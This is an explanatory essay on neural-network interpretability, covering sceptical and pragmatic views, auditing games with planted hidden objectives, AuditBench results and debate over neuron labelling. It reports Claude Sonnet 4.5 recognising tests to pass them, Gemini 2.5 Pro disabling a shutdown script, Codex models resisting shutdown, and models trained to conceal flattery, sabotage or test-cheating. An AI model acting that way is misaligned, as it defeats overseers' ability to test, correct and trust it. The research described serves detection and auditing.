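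The argument also depends on how much of a circuit is learned, so it should apply most strongly to the human cortex and least to innate circuits, such as much of a fly's brain. Lillicrap and Kording say good models are possible for the reflex that steadies our eyes when we turn our heads. They add that if brains turn out to be strongly modular or very noisy, they might even be easier to understand than artificial networks. Kording had earlier tried neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor, so his doubts extend to the methods as well as the brain.

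### Complex systems and a disappointing record

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is sceptical for a different reason. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have properties that their components lack. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules, and by the same reasoning researchers shouldn't try to explain a model neuron by neuron. As evidence, they point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

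Hendrycks and Hiscott expect useful rules at a higher level, as in the study of weather, whereas Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this sort of analogy carries over to brains. These views conflict more than they first appear to, so a sceptic can't combine the most pessimistic parts of each into one argument.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they say, the model could probably have been far smaller. This is persuasive about paragraphs, but an explanation could be much longer than a paragraph and still far shorter than the weights, since one terabyte is roughly a million books of a megabyte each. Biologists use thousand-page textbooks and still think cells can be explained.

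The sceptics' best argument is that any summary keeps the common patterns and drops the rare cases, and dangerous behaviour may well be among the rare cases. This limits the reply that an account only has to be compact enough for its purpose, because if the purpose is to rule out every dangerous behaviour, we don't know in advance which details we can leave out. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, has a similar worry about Cammarata's findings. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects but could still be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron representing socks.

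Then there is the field's record, which Hendrycks and Hiscott call "roughly nonexistent" in its returns. Some of their cases show only that a method was bad. Saliency maps, for instance, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of its layers to random values. Other cases are closer to the sceptical thesis:

- In the language model BERT, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most excited a neuron. With a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
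- DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When the format of the task changed slightly, the parts they had identified performed worse.
- DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

These failures to find a good account make it less likely that one is easy to find, but one could still exist. Hendrycks also has a stake in the alternative he recommends, because he helped to develop it: representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* also describes excitement in 2023 and disappointment by 2024–2025, when different teams mapped the same model and got different results, but it adds that the field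 is starting to feel exciting again.

Bengio, who co-wrote the textbook that the exclusive-or network comes from, went further in a talk for the Future of Life Institute in October 2024. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, he doesn't believe we will ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, though we may get some interesting clues. He didn't give those reasons in the passage Xataka prints, so his claim can only be taken as an expert's judgement. He put his hope in a different kind of AI that reaches its answers through steps people can interpret.

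Some interpretability researchers have similar doubts. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes one of them, Chris Olah, as saying that a large fraction of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Researchers could therefore miss much of what a network contains, even if every feature they did detect had a simple meaning.

### What AI help changes

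AI can remove the shortage of labour, but it can't shorten an account that is inherently long. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. If AI labelled each one in ten words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 300 working years to read all the labels, and wouldn't learn from them how the concepts interact.

More importantly, AI could also look for a shorter account that people have missed. If it found one, the sceptics would be wrong about that network. If it didn't, we wouldn't know whether no shorter account exists or the search missed it, since mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest description of every object. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that understanding some trained networks is impossible, but nobody has one for a large model.

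The hopeful reply is that people don't need to read the account, because a machine could store it and answer questions from it. A developer might ask whether a model gives worse medical advice to users who write poor English. The machine would find the relevant parts among millions, give a short answer and propose an intervention to test it. Lillicrap and Kording allow for something like this when they suggest that superhuman AI might understand networks that people never can.

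For this to work, the account must be more than a copy of the weights, or the developer could learn just as much by running the model. It must be organised so that the machine can predict what would happen under changed conditions and explain why. The developer's question must also have a short answer. "Which features led to this reply?" might have one, but if ten thousand influences each contributed a little, a short answer would be misleading however well the machine understood the network.

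Developers would also have to know what to ask. Nobody would think to ask about Nanda's pointed objects and socks, so the machine would have to search for dangers unprompted and decide which deserve a person's attention. It would then be doing most of the understanding, and people would depend on being able to check its findings.

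## The pragmatic view: partial answers to particular questions

Pragmatists judge a tool by whether it helps people answer a question they already have, such as why a model cheated on a task. They think complete reverse engineering is neither close nor necessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this view as a separate orientation from "ambitious" interpretability.

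The main statement of the view is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team published in December 2025. The team had itself been trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It still calls that approach one bet among several, but Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version "probably dead".

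The team's opening example comes from Anthropic, whose alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed an unexpected drop in the rate of misbehaviour, to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented being tested, then subtracted it. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of what else was happening in the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The work was still a success by the pragmatic standard, because changing the activations partly repaired a safety test that had stopped working.

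### Why the team changed course

One reason was that models had begun to show behaviour, such as recognising when they are being tested, that researchers could previously only speculate about. Most existing techniques work poorly on this behaviour because it occurs in large models that reason at length and use other software.

The other reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. The accuracy improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error would allow them to do. The team learned more from *proxy tasks*, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders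 did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model can recall facts about a given person or place.

The team's view of networks falls between the hopeful and the sceptical ones. The team thinks networks have some readable structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Past successes came from the readable part, and the team is willing to ignore the tail or just put limits on its effects. This is practical, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' worry about rare dangerous cases.

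Sometimes the pragmatic approach doesn't involve looking inside the network at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction came first. When the prompt said plainly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. (Another group, Palisade, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even then.)

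One reader objected in a comment on the essay that the most important discoveries rarely start from a practical goal. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone before they had the theories. The team accepts that this might be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. But they expect the field to do too much of it, because researchers enjoy it.

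### How an auditing game works

If tools are to be judged by the answers they give, someone has to know the right answers. An auditing game arranges this in four steps:

1. One group trains a behaviour or aim into a model, and usually trains the model not to admit it. Researchers call the result a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of people.
2. Investigators who don't know the secret examine the model with a given set of tools.
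3. The investigators say what they think the secret is, and a judge who knows it decides whether they are right.
4. Other investigators do the same with different tools, or with none, and the organisers compare success rates.

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that grades the chatbots' answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, and three of four human teams discovered it.

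Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes replacing the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success.

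But the game made that search unrealistically useful. As Google DeepMind's team points out, the investigators received a dataset that included some of the obviously suspicious documents used to plant the aim, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". Anthropic also developed and tested its agent on the same game, which may have inflated the score.

The company built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and 88% of its runs produced tests that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model in search of anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

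### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single hidden aim can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method that supplied only examples of the desired response or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. This gave four versions of each behaviour. The document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before they were trained not to,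 and on about 2% after the stronger method.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set-up. An attempt counted as a success if any of up to ten final guesses was right, which is a generous rule.

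| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes a wide range of prompts for the technique. The three best tools use no information from inside the network.

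Tools that read or change activations gave mixed results. On models trained with documents and the milder method of hiding, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and the milder method. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

A tool can do harm by distracting the agent. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents also missed good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the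 tool-to-agent gap, and they expect it may narrow as agents improve.

In some cases an interpretability tool clearly helped. One model argued against AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and regulation, but in 15 with the text-continuation tool and its helper.

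AuditBench therefore supports the pragmatists' way of judging tools better than it supports interpretability. Pragmatists can accept this because they advise trying the simplest method first and using whatever works. It is harder to accept for anyone who cites auditing games as evidence that looking inside a network is necessary.

Every AuditBench model has something to find, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of this. Under two different prompts, an AI auditor that read answers from an unmodified Llama model concluded that it had no hidden behaviour only about half the time. Most of the false alarms were vague, harmless-sounding goals. In a smaller exercise, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*,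 Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent. Together they identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of two benign ones, but the sabotaging models hadn't learned to hide what they were doing.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than the faults auditors most want to find in real models, which nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model intensively on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activity. A tendency that developed gradually over the whole of training might be spread much more thinly across the model's activity.

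Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model simply because its quirk was stronger.

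The models still differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led investigators to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average when given activations from unrelated prompts. In the most realistic method of adding a quirk, the researchers altered part of the model's original training data and repeated that stage of training, as if the quirk had been there from the start. The oracle's success rate on these models was only 10.8%.

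The researchers also made *distilled* copies by training clean models on answers from the models with quirks. For these copies, the rate was 16.3%, although they showed the quirks about as often as the originals. One possible explanation is that the original training texts had an unnatural style that the tools picked up and the copies didn't inherit.

Planted behaviours may inflate some tools' scores more than others, so even the ranking of tools may be unreliable. In AuditBench, interpretability tools helped with one kind of model and hurt with others. In the study by Szablewski and colleagues, the ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Most of the best results required comparing the model with a copy from before the quirk was added, and a new commercial model often has no such copy.

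The planted behaviour may also be weaker than its label suggests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen rather than Llama, met criteria set in advance. These included showing the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. If an investigator fails on one of the other six, the cause may be that the behaviour was too weak to find.

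Google DeepMind's team replies that model organisms are "far from perfect" but good enough for useful work, and it welcomes attempts to find and fix their flaws. Much of the criticism can be addressed. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways, including distilled copies, and matching the models on how strongly they show the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a model should keep its general abilities, and proposes measuring how natural its reasoning and activations are. According to that paper, Marks and colleagues reported only how often their model showed the target behaviour. The evidence against model organisms is also limited, because Szablewski and colleagues used harmless quirks and models with about a billion weights, far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

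Better ways of planting faults still won't show how closely planted faults resemble natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones, and its own test on natural behaviours found no benefit from tools that read activations. Auditors can also work on real models directly. Anthropic used its agents on Claude 4 before release, and they found several notable behaviours. But as with the audits Amodei described, we don't know how much the agents missed.

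### Whether deception can be studied on its own

The hopeful side has a different objection, which is that pragmatists may have chosen the harder task. Cammarata suggests that a whole network may be easier to understand than the parts we care about most. A feature for French text is easy to check, because anyone can tell which inputs are in French. Deception is harder to delimit, because writing fiction, bluffing in a game, being tactful and making an honest mistake all resemble it in some way. A direction that separates lies from truths in one set of examples might track any of these. To find out which, researchers would need to know what the related features do and what those features depend on, and they might have to map most of the network before they could isolate deception.

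Google DeepMind's team gives examples that make this objection more plausible. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a test made up of such thoughts, but miss a model that deceives strategically. The Sonnet 4.5 result has a similar weakness, because the direction that represented being tested may also have contained something related to misbehaviour. If so, subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doesn't believe this happened, but considers it important to check.

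Researchers can check this without a map of the whole network. For example, they could subtract the same direction in conversations where the model has no reason to suspect a test. If misbehaviour rose there too, the direction would probably contain more than they thought. Pragmatists also need only a detector that makes few enough mistakes to be useful alongside other evidence, not a feature that means deception and nothing else. For lies, the team concedes that it would be reasonable to wait for better natural examples to test a detector on.

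The objection shows that a partial tool is only as trustworthy as the examples used to test it, and good examples of strategic deception are scarce. It doesn't establish that the ambitious approach is quicker, because nobody has shown that a full map would isolate deception either.

### Brain–computer interfaces

Brain–computer interfaces are a well-established example of a useful tool without a full theory behind it. Typically, electrodes record from neurons in the motor cortex, an area that helps to control movement, while a paralysed person tries to move a hand or speak. A program learns which patterns of spikes accompany which attempted movements, then uses new patterns to move a cursor or produce words. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether these neurons represent muscle forces, directions of movement, or something that has no meaning at the level of single cells. The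 interfaces work without settling that debate because the program needs only a reliable relationship between the recorded activity and what the person is trying to do.

This kind of success counts as prediction, the first of the four senses of understanding, and it can be fragile. Electrodes shift and pick up different cells over time, so the relationship changes and the program often needs recalibrating.

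The user of an interface knows what they meant to do and sees at once when the cursor goes the wrong way, so the program gets constant corrections. An auditor who misses a hidden aim in a real model gets no such signal, because the result looks the same as an audit of a model without one.

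## Do single units have jobs that can be named?

An auditor can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether a neuron labelled "flattery" has anything to do with flattery, so the label has to be tested separately. The optimists' first premise, that trained networks contain parts whose jobs people can describe, also needs testing. Researchers have had machine-written labels for hundreds of thousands of neurons since 2023, but they still disagree about how many neurons have a job that a phrase can describe.

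### How automated labelling works

OpenAI's 2023 project set the pattern for much of the later work:

1. Run a large amount of text through the subject model and record the unit's activation at each token.
2. Show the explainer the passages with the strongest activations and ask it for a short label.
3. Give the label and some other passages to a second model, the simulator, and ask it to predict the unit's activation at each token.
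4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The correlation is 1 if the predicted and actual activations rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For example, suppose an explainer labels a neuron "fish", and the simulator uses that label to predict the neuron's activation on five words.

| Word | Actual activation | Predicted from "fish" |
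|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 8 | 10 |
| river | 1 | 0 |
| of | 0 | 0 |
| violin | 6 | 0 |

The actual activations average 3 and the predictions average 2. To get the correlation, we subtract these averages, multiply each pair of differences and add up the products, which gives 50. The squared differences in the two columns add up to 56 and 80, so we divide 50 by the square root of 56 × 80 and get about 0.75.

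That score is high for a label that misses the neuron's response to violins. If the label were "fish and violins" and the simulator predicted 6 for the last word, the score would rise to 0.99. But "fish" alone would also score 0.99 if the neuron ignored the last word. Leaving a second use out of a label therefore barely lowers its score when that use is rare in the test passages.

In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 wrote labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons, then used the labels to predict the neurons' activations. Its predictions scored about 0.15 on average on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages, and about 0.04 on random passages alone. A low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no describable job, because GPT-4 may have written a poor label or made poor predictions from a good one.

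High scores can also mislead, partly because a label may not hold beyond the text it was based on. In the sceptics' example of BERT, a neuron's apparent pattern disappeared with a different set of sentences, and a different, equally obvious one could appear. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google described this in 2021 and called it an interpretability illusion. One cause was that each collection of text covered only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Another was that BERT gives related sentences similar activations, so even an arbitrary direction can pick out a group with something in common.

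In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues put GPT-4's labels through two stricter tests. They first checked whether each neuron was active on all the inputs its label covered and on no others. They then intervened on the neuron to see whether it affected how the model used the labelled concept to produce its output. Even the labels with the highest GPT-4 scores had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no causal effect on the model's use of the labelled concept.

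The second result is less damaging than the first. If twenty neurons all carry a concept, changing one may do very little even though its label is right. But the 2023 method was meant to describe only which inputs activate a neuron, so a label that is wrong about those inputs is a failure of the method.

### Explainers that run their own experiments

An agent that chooses its own inputs can check whether a unit labelled "fish" should have been labelled "fish and violins", which an explainer limited to a fixed set of passages can't do. But agents failed to accurately describe almost half of the MIT test functions, which come from a collection called FIND. They typically missed what a function did in a small part of its range, which is the same kind of error as overlooking the violins.

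The MIT group's next agent, MAIA, studies image networks. It writes short programs that call tools, including an image generator and an image editor. If a neuron responds to photographs of men in bow ties, MAIA could remove the tie from one photograph, add it to a dog in another, and compare the activations. A collection of existing photographs might not contain such a pair. MAIA did about as well as human experts on artificial neurons for which the researchers knew the correct descriptions. But it could settle on a hypothesis too early and look mainly for evidence in its favour, so people still had to supervise it.

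These tests show that agents can name a neuron's job when it has one. They can't show how many neurons in a real network have describable jobs, because the researchers designed the artificial neurons in the tests to have them.

### The cat-and-car neuron, looked at again

The best-known neuron that seemed to have no single job is in InceptionV1 and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata helped make it famous by co-writing *Zoom In*. In October 2026 he withdrew his old interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for Goodfire that he calls a working hypothesis.

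Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. It also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables. The Hindustan Times reports that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and IBTimes UK reports that round shapes lower its activation. Cammarata had studied the network for thousands of hours, and says he saw the pattern about five seconds after he asked what the images had in common.

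He revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, in the revised version the neuron still detects cats and cars, and the V shape is the feature that underlies both. This is more careful than saying it was never a cat and car neuron. The best evidence for the claim is the examples that don't activate the neuron, since the things that do activate a neuron will nearly always have something in common if one looks hard enough.

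Cammarata also takes back a second famous example, the car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons in the next layer. He and Olah had read this as superposition, in which a network stores unrelated features in the same neurons to save space. If the dog neurons stored the car feature, some later neuron should combine them to recover it, but Cammarata reports that none does. He knows of no other published circuit that fits the original description.

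Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which is a bigger problem for the hopeful view than these two cases. Cammarata blames the network's design for making the later layers learn badly, and weak tools for making them look even worse. He trained a version with newer design features but the same size and training data, and says that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covers many kinds of car in the small versions, while separate neurons cover different kinds in the large ones. If small networks saved space by superposition, one would instead expect their neurons to respond to more mixtures of unrelated things.

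Cammarata proposes *recursive generalisation* to explain why some neurons still respond to several things. On this account, a neuron in training comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, but the combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

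The two explanations make different predictions. If a network puts unrelated features in the same neuron only because they rarely occur together, many pairings would work equally well, and networks trained from different random starting weights should end up with different pairings. If neurons branch, each new meaning should start close to an older one, and researchers can check for this in copies of the network saved during training. Cammarata says he followed the least interpretable neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1 and saw them take on meanings close to their existing ones.

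Earlier work on the same network doesn't decide between them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers, found curve detectors that nobody had seen among the neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. The same method could presumably split a neuron with offshoots into "diy" and "do it yourself". The extra curve detectors are harder to reconcile with Cammarata's view, because they suggest that a complete list of neurons can leave out features that the network represents across several neurons.

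### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not one measure

Cammarata's essay became news partly because it estimates that about 90% of neurons in a modern model are interpretable, whereas OpenAI's project had found 1.7% by its most generous measure. But thezvi, the newsletter that reprinted much of the essay, cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. A figure from a new audit of the old model helps show why.

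| Figure | Subject model | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | Neurons whose GPT-4 label scored above 0.7 |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | Neurons that Cammarata, working with AI tools, judged to have one main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits | Neuron poles judged to have one main job |

The neurons of GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the difference between 1.7% and 70% comes entirely from better tools and a different standard. Nobody has published how much each contributed. The 2023 standard was a score for how well GPT-4 could predict how strongly a neuron fires from word to word. "Fish" would have passed with 0.75, but a neuron with an obvious single meaning would have failed if GPT-4 predicted its firing poorly. The 2026 standard is a judgement about whether a neuron's responses belong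 together. Researchers could separate the two causes by rerunning the 2023 test on the same neurons with a current explainer and simulator.

The 70% and 90% figures differ in both the model studied and the unit counted. In networks like Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which can be strongly negative, so the neuron can be very active in either direction. The audit counts each direction, or pole, separately. If a neuron's positive pole responded to ships and its negative pole to tax law, the audit would count two poles with one job each, whereas a count of neurons would record one neuron with two jobs.

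Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% is rough, and says he kept a number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one. The figure depends on how many of the weaker activations are included and on how similar two things must be to count as one. For instance, a neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activity seemed unrelated but in fact predicted that the next word would be "boat". The labelling tool didn't detect this because it used only earlier words. In small samples where he considered only the strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

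In the audits, about another 7% of poles were classified as having two related jobs, and 2–4% as not yet understood. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind, and so about 3.3 million poles, of which roughly 65,000 to 130,000 would be not yet understood.

### What the critics dispute

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic and had differing objections.

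Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told readers that the work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He also said that Cammarata defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata replies, in effect, that a neuron with two or three meanings should be treated as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because those meanings function similarly in the network. He cares less about the exact count than about why the meanings share a neuron.

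This reply works only if we can tell what the network treats as similar without relying on our own ability to think of a link. Sometimes we can. thezvi quotes Cammarata on a neuron that fired mostly on the letters "pr", but also on scrambled-looking strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the web addresses and found words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali also led to "pr". Anyone can repeat that check. We can also test "V shape" with new pictures. A looser link, such as a shared mood, is harder to test because it could connect almost anything.

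Nanda's other objection is that labels for single neurons would be incomplete even if they were all true. His example, a pointed-object neuron that could contribute to a dangerous plan, depends on what neurons do in combination. According to HeadTopics, he thinks full understanding requires knowing this. Cammarata hopes labels will make this later work easier, which is the optimists' fourth premise, but labels for separate neurons aren't evidence for it.

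*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report that draws on MIT Technology Review, cites two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked with Huang on the 2023 tests of GPT-4's labels, said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

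Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, just as someone could have a true label for nearly every word in a foreign language and still be unable to follow a page of it. Hilton's figure seems to be about understanding the network as a whole rather than labeling its units, though the news report doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered with a parable. IBTimes UK calls it the sharpest of the sceptical replies but doesn't retell it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the essay made Yudkowsky slightly less pessimistic, "but not all that much".

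### What later experiments found

Potts's complaint was fair in October, when Cammarata's figures for language models came from audits he called preliminary. The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, appeared on 10 November. It examines the neurons of a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters. The model has groups of neurons called expert blocks, and it uses only a few blocks at a time. For each input, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these blocks, and the model's average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to judge neurons mainly by their strong activations. But if weak activity mattered only in rare situations, removing it would barely change the average, and rare situations are the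 ones that worry Nanda and the sceptics.

Next, the team defined a neuron's job by its connections instead of by whether the texts that activate it resemble one another. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped its activations into *modes* according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with overwhelmingly more causal importance than the rest. This answers Nanda better than the essay did, because it bases similarity on the network's connections and not on what a reader can imagine. However, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes, and the team concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

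Finally, agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model that read the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95% accuracy.
- The team switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then supplied activations simulated from the description. Where the neuron was highly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could possibly repair.
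- Agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The 95% is the weakest of these results. Random text seldom mentions ships, so "ships" would do well as a label for a neuron that responds only to the Titanic. Passages about other famous shipwrecks would be a much harder test. The simulation result is stronger because it requires the right activations in the right places and measures their effect on the model. The written texts show that the descriptions capture something that strongly activates the neurons, but a description that mentions only fish could pass this test for the fish-and-violin neuron.

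Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working outside Goodfire in a research programme run by Anthropic, published support for part of the claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what neurons contribute to the output, as well as what makes them fire. Each neuron adds a fixed direction, multiplied by its activation, to the list of numbers that represents a token. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" to the output when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's job is obvious from its output, but an automated description based on its inputs, which look like an arbitrary mixture, failed to mention that job.

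In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still have more than one job, since it could contribute different concepts at different times. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represent something related to the fact. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so little causal effect from single neurons, but not why the labels were so often wrong about the inputs.

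Named neurons also have some practical use, which would be unlikely if their labels were mostly invented. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their labels and contributions and used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer models worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into models.

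Both groups studied models with public weights, mostly on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but recalls that people first wanted interpretability because they hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data. A label that fits ten billion tokens of ordinary text may not fit in those situations, which is Bolukbasi's illusion on a much larger scale.

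On balance, the evidence now suggests that a large share of neurons in modern language models have a main job that a short phrase can describe, at least when they are strongly active. The claim that almost no neurons have an arbitrary mixture of jobs rests on looser judgements.

### Labels for parts of the brain

A person in a scanner can't listen to ten billion words, so neuroscientists who want to label voxels record the person's brain activity during several hours of spoken stories. They then fit an *encoding model*, a program that predicts each voxel's response from a language model's activations on the same words. They can run as much text as they like through the encoding model.

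Chandan Singh and colleagues described a method of this kind in 2023. They fed short phrases to the encoding model for a voxel, collected those with the highest predicted response, and asked a language model what the phrases had in common. To score this label, they had a language model write new text, some that fitted the label and some that didn't, and measured the difference in predicted response. The method often recovered the right answer on artificial test cases. For voxels, however, a good score showed only that the label described the encoding model, which might not represent the brain accurately.

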